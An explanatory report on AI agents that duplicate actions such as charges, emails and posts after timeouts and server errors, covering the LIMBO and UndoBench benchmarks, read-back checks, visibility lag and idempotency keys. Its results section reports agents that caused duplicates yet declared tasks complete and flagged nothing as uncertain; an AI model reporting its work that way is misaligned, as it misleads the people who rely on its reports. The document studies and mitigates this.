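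Agents duplicated writes more often after a 500 status than after a timeout, although the 500 gave them no more information about whether the write had taken effect. When a write had taken effect despite a 500, the frontier models duplicated it in 8% of episodes and the two weaker models in 47%. In one episode, GPT-5.4 mini received a 500 for an email that had been sent, sent it again without checking, and reported the task as completed. Models are probably quicker to assume that an action failed when they see "server error" than when they see "timeout".

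When a write committed late, checking did not stop the frontier models from duplicating it, and they did so in 56% of episodes. They looked for the write, found nothing because it had not happened yet, and sent it again. The models differed mainly in how readily they repeated the write. In one episode, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator about a timed-out LinkedIn post instead of posting again, and only one post appeared. Of the 84 late-commit episodes in which the agent never repeated the write, 99% ended without a duplicate.

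Under redelivery, duplicates occurred in 74% of the frontier models' episodes. The weaker models did almost as badly, because redelivery gives no model an error to react to. Duplicates were avoided mainly when the write carried an idempotency key or was harmless to repeat. The 74% therefore reflects LIMBO's mix of tools more than the quality of the models, and it would be lower if more of the services accepted keys.

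When a write had not run and the agents received a timeout or a 500 error, they completed the task in 99% of episodes and duplicated something in 0.6%, so they were not avoiding duplicates by giving up on the work. In episodes without a fault, they duplicated nothing.

Agents rarely reported the duplicates they caused. In 90% of the 1,279 baseline episodes with at least one duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete at the end. In 80%, it also listed no operation as uncertain, so a person reading the report would have had no reason to check.

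The agents also took no more care over actions they could not undo. After an ambiguous error, they repeated irreversible writes, such as emails, without checking in 9.6% of episodes, compared with 6.3% for reversible writes. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

All these rates come from only twelve kinds of task, so their margins of error are wide. For example, GPT-6 Astra's 25% rate after late commits has a 95% interval of 13% to 42%.

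The baseline also somewhat understates how often agents would duplicate actions under ordinary instructions, because every task asked for each action to happen exactly once. Li removed that request for six of the models and compared the same episodes with and without it. For faults that a query could clear up, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22%. Most of the increase came from the weaker models, whose rate rose from 29% to 51%, while the frontier models' rate rose from 4% to 7%. After late commits, the rate rose from 58% to 71%, and under redelivery it barely changed. Two paraphrases of the general instructions gave duplicate rates of 21% and 22%, compared with 22% for the original. When Li removed every statement in the tool descriptions about how soon new records show up in queries, the duplicate rate rose from 22% to 34%.

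### Retries that the model never sees

A model's caution makes no difference if another layer repeats the write first. Li tested this by adding a layer that automatically retried requests up to three times after timeouts, rate limits and server errors, as many client libraries do. The model saw only the final result.

Across four models, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. Every lost acknowledgement led to a duplicate before the model could check. Success fell most for the better models, which narrowed the gap between the best and worst from 20 percentage points to 3. GPT-6 Sol fell from 79% to 51% and Claude Opus 5.5 from 77% to 51%, while MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, the weakest of the four, fell from 59% to 48%.

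An ordinary test would have made the hidden retries look like an improvement. Task success was 100% for all four models because the required charges, posts and emails all existed at the end. The average episode took 6.6 tool calls instead of 8.7, and 0.7 simulated minutes instead of 1.7. Episodes were shorter partly because the agents no longer saw the errors that would have prompted them to check.

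Li also tested automatic retries only after a rate limit or a 503 status, both of which guarantee in LIMBO that the action did not run. Exactly-once success stayed within one point of the baseline for all four models. Automatic retries therefore cause duplicates only when the action may have run despite the error.

In the invented example of a thousand writes, five went through but lost their replies, and one took effect after the timeout. At LIMBO's average rates, a frontier model would duplicate 0.5% of the five and 56% of the one, or about 0.6 duplicates per thousand writes. Hidden retries would duplicate all six if the service could not recognise repeats, roughly ten times as many. The comparison is loose because LIMBO's averages include some writes that are safe to repeat, but it suggests that a frontier model's duplicates come mostly from slow requests, even where lost replies are five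 times as common.

### UndoBench and the timing of the fault

An agent may fail a task with a fault in it simply because it could not have done the task anyway. To separate the two, Sah and colleagues ran every UndoBench task in pairs. Both runs started from the same conditions, but only one had a fault. The recovery rate counts only the pairs in which the agent succeeded without the fault:

recovery rate = pairs in which both runs succeeded ÷ pairs in which the run without a fault succeeded

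UndoBench has 36 workflows in eight areas of business software, including payments, databases and messaging. Sah and colleagues kept twelve of them for the final test. In the main study, they ran two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, on 2,880 pairs of runs, each with one run without a fault and one in which an acknowledgement was lost. The agents succeeded in 2,406 of the runs without a fault, or 84%. In 1,124 of those 2,406 pairs, they also succeeded in the faulty run, a recovery rate of 47%.

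The study compared three ways of handling errors. Under the simplest, *naive retry*, the harness resent any failed call up to three times, with a longer pause each time. This led to duplicates in 512 of 960 trials (53%), including all 400 trials of the five workflows in which nothing on the service's side blocked a repeat. Sah and colleagues then tested two commercial models, and naive retry produced duplicates in 66% of trials with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51% with GLM-5.2.

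These rates are far above the 0.5% that Li found for frontier models after the same fault, mainly because UndoBench's harness repeated the call automatically. LIMBO's baseline let the model decide whether to retry.

Both tests included Gemini 3.8 Flash. It caused duplicates in 14% of LIMBO's baseline episodes when a query could reveal the outcome, compared with the 66% in UndoBench. The tests also differ in their tasks and services, so the retry policy may not explain the whole gap. But LIMBO's own automatic retries also raised Gemini's duplicate rate, from 26% to 49% across all faults.

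For four workflows in UndoBench, Sah and colleagues also varied whether the fault struck before the action changed anything, partway through the change, or after the change but before the confirmation. The table gives the recovery rates for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 combined. The right-hand column shows the rates when the software tried to look up the result before resending the call.

| When the fault struck | Naive retry | Look up the result, then retry if needed |
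|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% |
| During the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43% | 75% |

If the fault occurs before the change is made, repeating the call is safe, so checking first brings no benefit. Sah and colleagues tested this condition on all twelve workflows and found no duplicates in the 3,028 trials where the agent had succeeded without a fault. Naive retry recovered 78% of the time in this condition, but only 21% when the fault came after the change. The models and the retry rule were the same in both conditions, so the timing of the fault accounts for the difference.

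A fault during the change is the hardest to recover from because it leaves the action half done. Naive retry recovered none of the workflows and produced duplicates in 82.5% of trials. Attaching an idempotency key to each call also recovered none, because recognising a repeated call does not repair a half-finished change.

Checking the current state before retrying worked in only one of the four workflows, a deployment in which the new version of a service was already running but not yet receiving traffic. The agent found the new version and moved the traffic to it without deploying again. In the storage workflow, the check could not detect a half-finished upload, so the agent uploaded the file again. In the Git workflow, the interrupted command left a lock file that blocked further commands. An agent therefore sometimes needs a way to repair what an interrupted action left behind, as well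 as a way to find out what happened.

### Reports from working systems

Outside simulations, accounts of agents duplicating actions in real use are few and hard to verify.

Schuchardt describes a support agent that created tickets in Jira, a system for tracking work. The agent's framework waited eight seconds for a reply, but Jira often took twelve under load, so the agent treated slow successes as failures and tried again. A later attempt to merge the duplicates also timed out and made things worse. By the end of the morning, there were six tickets for one email.

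In another of Schuchardt's cases, a customer received the same welcome email fourteen times in nine minutes. Schuchardt attributes this to three retries in each of four runs, but that makes twelve emails, or sixteen counting each run's original email. None of the five accounts names a company or includes logs.

*At-least-once tool calls*, a post on the forum of CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, describes a smaller case in which a coordinating agent passed a task to a worker agent and both retried it. With two attempts at each level, the same summary email went out four times. The poster says it is an AI agent from a studio that builds tools for agents, and nobody else in the thread confirms the incident.

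In *MCP tool timeout error even though tool calls succeed*, a support thread for the voice-agent toolkit LiveKit, a user reports that an agent kept announcing failures even though the calendar events it had tried to create were appearing normally. LiveKit waited only five seconds for a tool by default, and the calendar service could take longer. The user does not mention duplicate events, but an agent that retried after those errors could have created some.

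None of these accounts shows how often agents duplicate actions in ordinary use. According to a tianpan.co post, agents retry 15% to 30% of tool calls, but the post attributes this figure to unnamed industry reports, and many of those retries would be harmless. The measured duplicate rates all come from simulations and apply only to cases where a fault has occurred.

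## Checking the outside world before retrying

In LIMBO, frontier models rarely duplicated a write after a lost acknowledgement, because they looked for it before sending it again. Such a query is called a read-back. A developer can also build read-backs into the harness, so that they happen before every retry whatever the model would have chosen. Mansoor and colleagues designed a procedure of this kind, verify-before-retry, as a wrapper, a layer of software around each tool that deals with errors before the model sees them. For the $1,200 charge, it works like this:

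1. The wrapper sends the charge, with an idempotency key in case the service accepts one.
2. If the service confirms the charge, the wrapper reports success. If the service clearly refuses it, the wrapper reports failure.
3. If the response is ambiguous, as a timeout is, the wrapper pauses and then queries the billing service.
4. If the charge is present, the wrapper reports success and sends nothing more.
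5. If the charge is absent, the wrapper sends it again with the same key.
6. If the query is inconclusive, the wrapper pauses and checks again.
7. When the wrapper runs out of attempts, it reports failure.

The third answer, inconclusive, keeps the wrapper from treating a lack of evidence as evidence that nothing happened. A query can itself time out, or the service may offer no way to look the action up. But if every check was inconclusive, the wrapper's last step still reports a failure, and the model may then charge the customer again. Reporting an unknown outcome would be more accurate.

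Checks are often inconclusive. Sah and colleagues found that a public query could reveal the action's result in five of UndoBench's twelve test workflows. In the other seven, which included both payment workflows, the check returned "unknown" and the software stopped without resending. Stopping avoided every duplicate. It also counted as a full recovery, but only because the action had always gone through in this part of the test. If the request had been lost, stopping would have left the work undone.

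### Checking the whole result

A check needs a definition of success. Mansoor and colleagues use a postcondition, a statement about the outside world that is true only if the action had all its intended effects. For a task that records an invoice, theirs is

[the row exists] ∧ [its invoice number matches] ∧ [its amount matches]

where ∧ means "and". A check for the row alone would also pass if the service had created the row and then crashed before filling in the amount.

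If an agent checks only whether a matching record exists, it can wrongly conclude that its action took effect or that it didn't. Suppose the agent looks for any $1,200 charge to the customer and finds last month's. It will conclude that this month's charge went through, and the invoice will stay unpaid. The opposite error occurred in UndoBench's storage workflow, where the query returned only finished files and so missed the half-finished upload.

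A check can also be too strict. If the agent looks for a charge with the description "March invoice" and the service has shortened the description, the check won't find the charge and the agent will charge the customer again. The safest check looks for a unique identifier that the service stores unchanged, such as the invoice number. It should also count the matches, because checking only that a charge exists won't reveal that the customer was charged twice.

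Software can't work out a postcondition from the tool call alone, so someone has to write one for each kind of action. Mansoor and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge the result when the data has no fixed structure, though the check would then depend on the model's judgement.

### The Verified Tool Calls experiment

Mansoor and colleagues tested their wrapper in a simulator with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two tasks. In one, the agent activated a customer's account and sent one welcome message. In the other, it recorded an invoice. The simulator injected timeouts, delayed visibility, partial writes and conflicts with other users at three levels. The chance of a timeout, for example, was 5% at the low level, 20% at the medium and 35% at the high. They ran each combination of task, fault level and method 25 times, for a total of 300 runs.

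| Task | Fault level | Runs with duplicates, baseline | Runs with duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% |
| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% |

At the high fault level, the wrapper also raised task success on customer activation from 64% to 100%. On the invoice task, success was at least 96% with either method, so a test that checked only the final state would have shown almost no benefit.

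Mansoor and colleagues describe the reduction in duplicates as significant in every setting, but by their own figures it isn't significant for customer activation at the low and medium levels, where the p-values are 0.050 and 0.062. The p-values in the other four settings are below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The baseline matters more, because its prompt told the agent to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the wrapper would help an agent that was free to check for itself. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) treats blind retry only as a lower reference point and calls for a stronger baseline, in which the agent checks, waits and uses idempotency keys.

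Li later tested verify-before-retry, without automatic keys, on four models that could already check for themselves. Exactly-once success barely changed for GPT-6 Sol (79% without it and 78% with it), Claude Opus 5.5 (77% both times) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (74% and 73%). It rose from 59% to 62% for MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, the weakest of the four. The stronger models already did most of what the wrapper does, and most of the remaining duplicates came from faults that a check cannot detect.

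In a separate test on customer activation, Mansoor and colleagues compared three versions of the agent. The baseline caused duplicates in about 42% of runs, the full wrapper in 28%, and a version that checked but never retried in 20%. The last version also had the highest task success, at 80% compared with 72% for the full wrapper. This may be due more to the simulator than to any drawback of retries. The simulator's timeouts occur after the service has started on the request, so an agent that never retries seldom leaves work undone. If requests also got lost on the way, that agent would fail more often.

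### When the record is behind the event

Even with the wrapper, 16% to 20% of runs at the higher fault levels produced duplicates. One likely cause is visibility lag, the delay between a write taking effect and showing up in queries. Many services answer searches from a separate copy of their data, which they update slightly later. A query during the lag returns nothing even though the customer has already paid.

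Payment companies document such lags, but the safe query differs between companies. Stripe warns developers in *Search* not to search for a charge immediately after making it. New data normally becomes searchable in under a minute, but it can take longer during an outage, which is also when timeouts are likely. Stripe recommends using its list queries instead, which don't have this delay. Chargebee, another billing service, states in *Read consistency* that a list may miss a recent write and that only a request for a single record is sure to reflect every write completed before it.

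An agent that learned to trust lists at Stripe would therefore make mistakes at Chargebee. To request a single record instead, the agent needs the record's identifier, and a new charge's identifier usually arrives in the reply that got lost. In the invoice example, the agent can request the invoice, whose number it already knows, and check whether it is marked as paid.

LIMBO includes both lagging and up-to-date queries. Its email search and one of its ticket searches lag by two minutes, and one social platform's listing lags by three. When an acknowledgement was lost and the agent checked before resending, Li found duplicates in 13.4% of episodes where the query lagged and 0.8% of those where it was up to date.

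The invented figures from the thousand writes, scaled up to 100 timeouts, show how much an empty result should reassure an agent. Suppose the agent queries the service immediately and lag hides 30% of the charges that went through.

| Hidden state | Timeouts | Empty result, no lag | Empty result, 30% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never executed | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Executed, reply lost | 50 | 0 | 15 |
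| Still in flight | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 65 |

With the lag, 65 of the 100 queries find nothing. In 25 of those cases the charge has gone through or soon will, so the chance that a retry creates a duplicate is

(15 + 10) ÷ 65 = 38.5%

With no lag, the chance is 10 ÷ 50 = 20%. Before the check it was 60%.

Checking is still well worth doing. Per 100 timeouts, an agent that always retried would cause 60 duplicate charges. If it retried only after an empty result, it would cause 25 with the lag and 10 without it, and it would still send the 40 charges that never ran.

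If the search copy is two minutes behind, a second query one second later will miss the charge for the same reason as the first. The agent has to wait out the lag before another empty result is much evidence that the charge didn't go through.

The remaining 20% comes from requests still in flight, not from lag. It therefore depends on how often the service is slow, and checking helps least when the service is overloaded. In the overloaded version of the example, where 10 writes in a thousand were slow instead of 1, a query with no lag would leave 4 lost requests and 10 slow ones, so a retry after an empty result would create a duplicate 71% of the time. If a faulty router lost 24 requests and only 1 was slow, the figure would be 4%.

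### Why checking alone cannot be enough

One LIMBO episode shows a careful agent failing in this way. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a release announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement and published it again. Then it listed the posts once more, finished the other steps and reported the task complete. The original request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, so the announcement appeared twice.

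A better query would not have helped, because the action had not yet taken effect at the time of the check. Li tested retry software that could read the true current state of every service with no lag. When actions committed late, it still produced duplicates in 46% of episodes, compared with 61% for agents working without it.

Li also proved that every method based only on checking has this weakness. Take a write that is not idempotent and accepts no key, and suppose it times out at time t₀. In the first of two possible worlds, the request got lost and will never take effect. In the second, it takes effect δ seconds after the timeout. Let λ be the visibility lag in seconds. Li's Proposition 1 is about any policy that chooses its actions only from what it observes:

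If the policy is certain to complete the task within T seconds in the first world, it is certain to create a duplicate in the second world whenever δ > T + λ.

The proof has four steps:

1. In the first world, the original request never takes effect. The policy can complete the task only by sending the request again, so it must do so by t₀ + T.
2. In the second world, the original request has not taken effect by then, so every query up to that moment returns the same result as in the first world.
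3. The policy has made the same observations in both worlds, so it acts in the same way and sends the request again in the second world too.
4. The original request then takes effect at t₀ + δ, in addition to the repeat.

The λ in the condition is a margin. The argument already works for any δ greater than T, because a query cannot show a request that has not taken effect, no matter how fresh the data is.

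No waiting time is long enough to rule out a duplicate unless there is a limit on how long the original request can be delayed. Suppose an agent always gets the charge through within ten minutes of a timeout, and the lag is one minute. If the original request is delayed by more than eleven minutes, the customer pays twice. Even if the agent allowed an hour instead, a request delayed by two hours would still cause a duplicate.

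The theorem applies only to policies that are certain to finish the job in the first world. An agent that sometimes gives up can avoid the duplicate, at the risk of leaving the invoice unpaid. The theorem also doesn't establish how often duplicates happen, which depends on how common long delays are.

It also assumes that queries return the same results in both worlds, but a better status query could return different ones. Liu and colleagues distinguish a weak "not found" from an authoritative lookup. A weak "not found" could mean that the request never ran, that it is still running, or that its effect is not yet visible. The authoritative lookup in their simulator reads the state of the original operation and can report that it is still pending. It returns "not executed" only if the operation has ended without any effect and cannot take effect later.

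Such a lookup is harder to provide in practice. A billing service can report on a charge waiting in its own queue, but it has no record of a request still held up in the network. For an answer of "not executed" to stay true, the service would have to refuse the request if it arrived later.

### How a time limit restores safety

If the provider guarantees that no request can take effect more than Δ seconds after the timeout, the agent can check safely by waiting until t₀ + Δ + λ before it queries the service. By then, either the original request will never take effect, or it already has and the lag has passed, so the query will show it. An empty result therefore proves that the charge did not happen.

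With a limit of 120 seconds and a lag of 60 seconds, the agent has to wait three minutes after the timeout before it can trust an empty result. It can trust a positive result at any time, so an agent that queries repeatedly can stop as soon as the charge appears.

The receiver has to enforce the time limit, since the harness's own timeout does not stop the charge. An expiry time in the request lets the receiver do this.

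Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, describes such a mechanism in the documentation for its test network. Each signed request carries a timestamp and a period of validity, five seconds by default and sixty at most, and the server rejects any request it cannot process within that period. If the exchange's matching engine takes more than ten seconds to respond, the interface returns the error "execution status unknown", and Binance tells developers to query the status. An agent could wait for the request to expire, allow for any lag, and then query the status. This works only if the agent's clock and the exchange's roughly agree.

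The Solana blockchain uses a block count instead of a clock to decide when a transaction expires. Each transaction includes a blockhash, which identifies a recent block and expires after 150 more blocks, or about 1 minute 19 seconds. Solana's *Retrying Transactions* warns developers not to sign a replacement before then, because the network could accept both transactions. Once the blockhash has expired, they can discard a dropped transaction and sign a new one.

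Li notes that few interfaces document a limit on processing time, and none of LIMBO's tools do. An agent or harness can assume a limit based on past delays, but the protection fails whenever a request takes longer than that.

### What waiting achieved in LIMBO

In Li's baseline episodes with late commits, 123 agents chose on their own to wait at least a minute before resending the write, and all 123 created a duplicate. Nearly all were using queries with a documented lag. They waited for the length of the lag, but they counted from the error instead of from the moment the write took effect, which they could not know.

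In the invoice example, suppose the charge times out after 30 seconds, takes effect at 90 seconds and becomes visible two minutes later, at 210 seconds. An agent that waits two minutes from the timeout checks too early, at 150 seconds. The customer has already paid, but the query returns nothing, so the agent charges again.

Li then tested software that did the waiting for the agent. When a model tried to resend a write whose outcome was unknown, the software held the call until an assumed limit, plus any documented lag, had passed since the original request. It then checked for the original write and let the call through only if that write was absent. Li ran four models under both of LIMBO's late-commit faults. One has a fixed delay of 90 seconds, and the other has a variable delay that is often short but sometimes much longer, up to two hours.

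The table gives exactly-once success and the average simulated length of an episode.

| Assumed limit | Success, 90-second delay | Episode length | Success, long-tailed delay | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model decides) | 39% | 2.9 min | 34% | 2.8 min |
| 60 seconds | 43% | 3.2 min | 42% | 2.9 min |
| 120 seconds | 99% | 3.8 min | not tested | |
| 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 min | 67% | 6.1 min |
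| 15 minutes | not tested | | 71% | 14.3 min |
| 1 hour | not tested | | 84% | 49.9 min |

With the fixed delay, success rose sharply once the assumed limit exceeded the true one. An assumed limit of 60 seconds was too short and helped little. A limit of 120 seconds solved the problem almost completely and added less than a minute to the average episode.

With the long-tailed delays, each improvement in success took much more time. Raising the limit from five minutes to an hour increased success by 17 percentage points but made the average episode eight times as long. The delay was no longer than an hour in 82% of the simulated cases. In the rest, the check after an hour still found nothing, so every agent that tried to resend the write created a duplicate.

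These success rates depend on the delays Li chose. None exceeded two hours, so software programmed with this limit could have waited slightly longer and been safe every time. With real services, the longest possible delay is usually unknown.

Better timing would save much of the waiting but not all of it. Li also tested software that could see requests in flight and waited exactly as long as each one needed. It reached 99% success with the long-tailed delays, but the average episode still took 19.5 minutes. Offering idempotency keys on every write gave 92% success in under a minute, because an agent with a key can resend a request without first finding out whether the original took effect.

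### When a check does more harm than none

It seems obvious that being able to check is better than not being able to. In LIMBO, the opposite was true for writes that were not idempotent. Li compared how often frontier models duplicated them after a lost acknowledgement, a misleading 500 status, a late commit or a partial batch:

| Can the agent look up the write? | Duplicate rate |
|---|---|
| Yes, with up-to-date results | 28% |
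| Yes, but results lag | 31% |
| No | 13% |

The difference came from what the agents did next. When a query was available, they used it in 96% of episodes if its results were up to date and in 89% if the results lagged. When the query returned nothing, they often took this as proof that the write had failed and sent the write again. When no query was available, they asked the human operator in 87% of episodes.

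The up-to-date queries were accurate about the present, but they misled agents because a post that didn't exist yet could still appear a minute later. When the only fault was a lost acknowledgement, the same queries worked very well.

The 13% is partly due to LIMBO's simulated operator, who always knows the truth. A real employee might look at the same incomplete list as the agent and approve a mistaken retry. The figure also comes from only one kind of write, posts on the social platform X, so it may not hold for payments or emails.

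How agents interpret an empty result can also depend on irrelevant details. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 a "not found" result without saying whether the lookup could miss pending or recent writes. The models chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list of possible actions than when it came later. A tool could make an empty result less ambiguous by also returning, for example, the time up to which its data is complete and whether an earlier request could still take effect.

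## Idempotency and idempotency keys

If an action is idempotent, the agent can repeat it without checking or waiting to find out what happened to the first request, because repeating it has no further effect. Brooker (2014), discussing queues that promise to deliver each task exactly once, knows of no good solution that covers every kind of side effect and suspects that none exists. But some solutions work very well in practice, and Brooker calls idempotence the simplest of them.

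### What the definition requires

Write s for the state of the outside world and f(s) for its state after an operation. The operation is idempotent if, for every s,

f(f(s)) = f(s)

"Set the invoice's status to paid" is idempotent, since setting it again leaves it paid. "Add $10 to the customer's credit" is not, because running it twice turns a balance of $50 into $70 instead of $60.

The definition covers only effects that matter to the people involved. A repeated request adds a line to a log and uses some server time, but engineers still call the operation idempotent.

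An idempotent operation also doesn't have to return the same reply each time. If an agent deletes a saved card twice, the service may answer "deleted" the first time and "not found" the second, but the card is gone in both cases. In LIMBO, refunding a charge twice returns a 409 error, yet Li classes refunds as naturally idempotent. An agent that retries a refund after a lost acknowledgement will therefore get an error about a refund that worked, and it may wrongly report that the customer is still owed the money.

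A deletion followed by a re-creation is a harder case. Suppose the agent deletes a customer's saved card and the reply gets lost. The customer then adds the same card again, and the agent's retry deletes it. Two deletions in a row are harmless, but these two had something in between. *Faux idempotence*, a programmer's cautionary essay, warns that almost every attempt to apply X twice ends up as X, then Y, then X, where Y is outside the programmer's control. A retry is harmless in these conditions only if

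f(g(f(s))) = g(f(s))

where g is whatever other people and programs did between the two attempts.

"Set the status to paid" fails this stricter test. If an accountant marks the invoice as refunded before the retry arrives, the retry changes it back to paid. A late commit can cause the same problem without a retry. If a manager rejects an expense while an agent's request to approve it is still in flight, the request can arrive afterwards and approve the expense.

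A series of idempotent steps may not be idempotent as a whole. Suppose a task copies a product's current price of $40 into a quote and then sets the product's price to $50. Each step is safe to repeat by itself. But if a program crashes and reruns the whole task, it copies the new price, and the quote changes to $50.

### Conditional writes

Conditional writes are the guarded writes mentioned earlier, such as "set the status to paid, but only if the record is at version 7". The service raises the version number with every change, so if both copies of the request include the condition, whichever arrives first moves the record to version 8 and the service refuses the other.

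A version number is a better condition than a status because it never returns to an earlier value. If a request charges an invoice only when its status is "unpaid", and someone later refunds the charge and reopens the invoice, the status returns to "unpaid" and a delayed copy of the request would charge the invoice again.

A refusal means the record is no longer at version 7, but either the agent's first attempt or somebody else may have changed it. The agent has to read the record to find out which.

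Databases can also prevent duplicates by rejecting a second record with the same name or number. Three of UndoBench's twelve test workflows had some built-in protection against duplicates. One only overwrote a traffic setting, one used a database that rejected a repeat of the same structural change, and one used Git, which rejected a second tag with the same name. Naive retry after a lost acknowledgement caused no duplicates in any of the three. But preventing duplicates did not ensure that agents finished the job. In the database workflow, Sah and colleagues found that agents recovered in only 52% of the runs they could otherwise complete.

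| Type of write | Example | Immediate repeat | Repeat after someone else changes the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent by nature | Set the status to paid | Has no further effect | Overwrites the other person's change |
| Conditional | Set the status to paid only if the version is 7 | The service refuses it | The service refuses it |
| With an idempotency key | Charge $1,200 under key K | The service recognises it and does nothing | The service recognises it and does nothing |

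A key can protect operations that are not naturally idempotent, such as charging a card or adding $10, from being duplicated. For example, "add $10" becomes idempotent when it is changed to "carry out credit number 5531, which adds $10, unless you have already done so". Li found that, in episodes where a fault hid an action that had taken effect or later would, frontier models duplicated naturally idempotent writes in none of the episodes, writes that accepted a key in 1.5%, and non-idempotent writes that they could look up but that did not accept a key in around 30%.

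### How a service handles a key

HTTP, the protocol that carries most of these calls, defines GET (read), PUT (replace) and DELETE requests as idempotent, but not POST, which is usually used to create something such as a charge. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes a standard way to make POST requests safe to repeat. It is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, and the working group may still change it. Many payment companies already use keys, but in different ways. PayPal calls its version PayPal-Request-Id, and Square puts the key in the body of the request.

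For the $1,200 charge, the process works like this:

1. The harness generates a key, normally a long random string, and saves it before sending anything. If it saved the key only afterwards, a crash could leave it with a charge in progress and no key to retry with.
2. The service combines the key with something that identifies the sender, so that nobody can read another customer's reply by guessing a key.
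3. The service claims the key by adding it to a table that can hold each key only once. It also stores a fingerprint of the request, such as a checksum of its contents.
4. The service charges the card.
5. The service saves the result under the key and replies.

The service has to claim the key in a single indivisible step. If it first looked for the key and then added it, two copies of the request arriving together could both pass the check before the key was added, and the service would charge the card twice.

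The table shows how Jena and colleagues recommend answering each kind of request, and what an agent can do next.

| What the service finds | Its answer | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| A new key | Runs the request | Continue |
| A known key, and the first request has finished | Replies in line with the completed request | Continue |
| A known key, and the first request is still running | Error 409 | Wait, then resend with the same key |
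| A known key with different contents | Error 422 | Resend the original contents, or settle the first request before using a new key |
| No key, though the operation requires one | Error 400 | Add a key and send again |

The check for different contents protects against missed charges. Suppose an agent bills three customers and uses the key "march-billing" for all of them. Without the check, the service would charge the first customer and return that customer's receipt for the other two requests. The agent might then report three charges when only one was made. With the check, the agent gets two errors and can correct the mistake.

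How strict this check is depends on what goes into the fingerprint. Jena and colleagues allow a service to compare the whole request or only selected fields. A service that compares everything will reject a retry in which the model has only reworded the description of the charge, while one that compares just the customer, amount and currency will accept that retry as a repeat.

### What to return when the first attempt failed

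Services differ in how they answer a repeated request when the first attempt ended in an error. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that in v1, the older version of its API, the company saves the status code and body of the first reply once it has begun to carry out the request. Every repeat gets that same reply, even if it was a 500 error. Stripe saves nothing if the request failed validation or conflicted with another request, so the agent can try those again.

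Returning a saved 500 prevents a second charge but doesn't show whether the first one happened. An agent that keeps resending the same key will get the same 500 for as long as Stripe keeps the key. Stripe tells developers to look up the object, inspect the request in its dashboard, or watch for webhooks, which are automatic notifications of events. It also advises them to attach their own identifier to each new object so they can match a later notification to the original request. After an incident, Stripe tries to repair failed operations and sends webhooks for the objects it creates. It doesn't guarantee that it will resolve every operation, and the saved 500 doesn't change even when it does.

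*stripe v2*, a blog post on the newer interface, describes this as a big problem for users, whose best hope was that a Stripe engineer would eventually repair the charge by hand. In v2, according to Stripe's *API v2 overview*, repeating a successful request changes nothing and returns an updated reply. If the first request failed or only partly succeeded, Stripe runs the failed work again without repeating side effects. If it can no longer complete the work, it returns an error explaining why.

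The draft standard has moved in a similar direction. Its previous version, *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), recommended returning the result of the first operation, "success or an error". The 2026 version recommends a reply consistent with the request having completed as the user intended. This leaves more room to retry failed work, but the working group is still discussing the change.

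### A crash between the charge and the record

The guarantee depends on the service recording the key and making the change together. If it does one before the other, a crash in between breaks the guarantee:

| Order of work | What remains after the crash | What a retry does |
|---|---|---|
| Charge the card, then record the key | A charge, but no key | Charges the card again |
| Record the key as finished, then charge the card | A key, but no charge | Returns success and leaves the invoice unpaid |
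| Do both in one transaction | Both or neither | Gives the right result |

A database transaction is a group of changes that the database makes completely or not at all. It solves the problem when the action's effect is a change in that database, such as adding $10 to a credit balance.

Charging a card also involves the customer's bank, and no transaction in the billing service's database can include the bank's records. The billing service therefore has to store a key of its own, send it to the bank with the charge, and reuse it after a crash. If the bank passes the charge on to another company, it has to do the same, and the protection against duplicate charges ends at the first system that ignores keys.

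Marking the key "in progress" before the charge doesn't avoid this. If the service crashes, the key stays in that state and every retry gets a 409. If the marker expires after a minute, a request that takes longer will lose it before finishing, and a retry will start a second charge. The service can't tell whether the bank has made the charge, just as the agent can't tell whether the service has carried out its request.

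The same problem limits what a developer can do for a service that doesn't accept keys. *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Forgot to Send*, an article for agent developers, suggests having the software around the tool store each result under a key, use a short-lived lock to stop simultaneous copies of a request, and return the stored result for any repeat. This works once a result has come back. After a lost acknowledgement there is no result to store, so the software must still either resend the request or give up.

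### How long a key lasts

Services keep keys for a limited time, and the draft standard requires them to publish their expiry rules. Stripe keeps a key for at least 24 hours in v1 and recognises repeats for 30 days in v2. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of only 30 minutes.

A retry sent after the key has expired counts as a new request. This can easily happen when an agent pauses overnight for a manager's approval, or when a workflow crashes on Friday and resumes on Monday. Stripe advises developers not to resend an unresolved v1 request after 24 hours, whether with the old key or a new one. They should check the records to find out what happened, and contact Stripe if they can't tell.

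Expiry also matters if the original request arrives very late. Suppose the agent retries after a minute, the retry charges the card, and the service deletes the key half an hour later. If the original request then arrives, the service has no record of the key and charges the card again. With the long-tailed delays that Li invented for LIMBO, about a quarter of late requests would arrive after a 30-minute key had expired. Real requests are probably delayed that long much less often, but a duplicate is possible whenever a request can arrive after its key has been deleted.

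A service can close this gap by refusing requests older than its records. Jena and colleagues allow a service to require keys that include a time, which would let it reject an expired key instead of treating it as new. A service could also keep each key until the client confirms receiving the reply, but it would then need another rule for clients that never confirm.

### Proof that reusing one key is enough

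Li's Proposition 2 sets out what a service must do for retries to be completely safe. It has three conditions:

1. The service carries out the request under each key at most once.
2. It answers repeats with the original outcome.
3. If a batch stops partway, a repeat with the same key continues from where it stopped.

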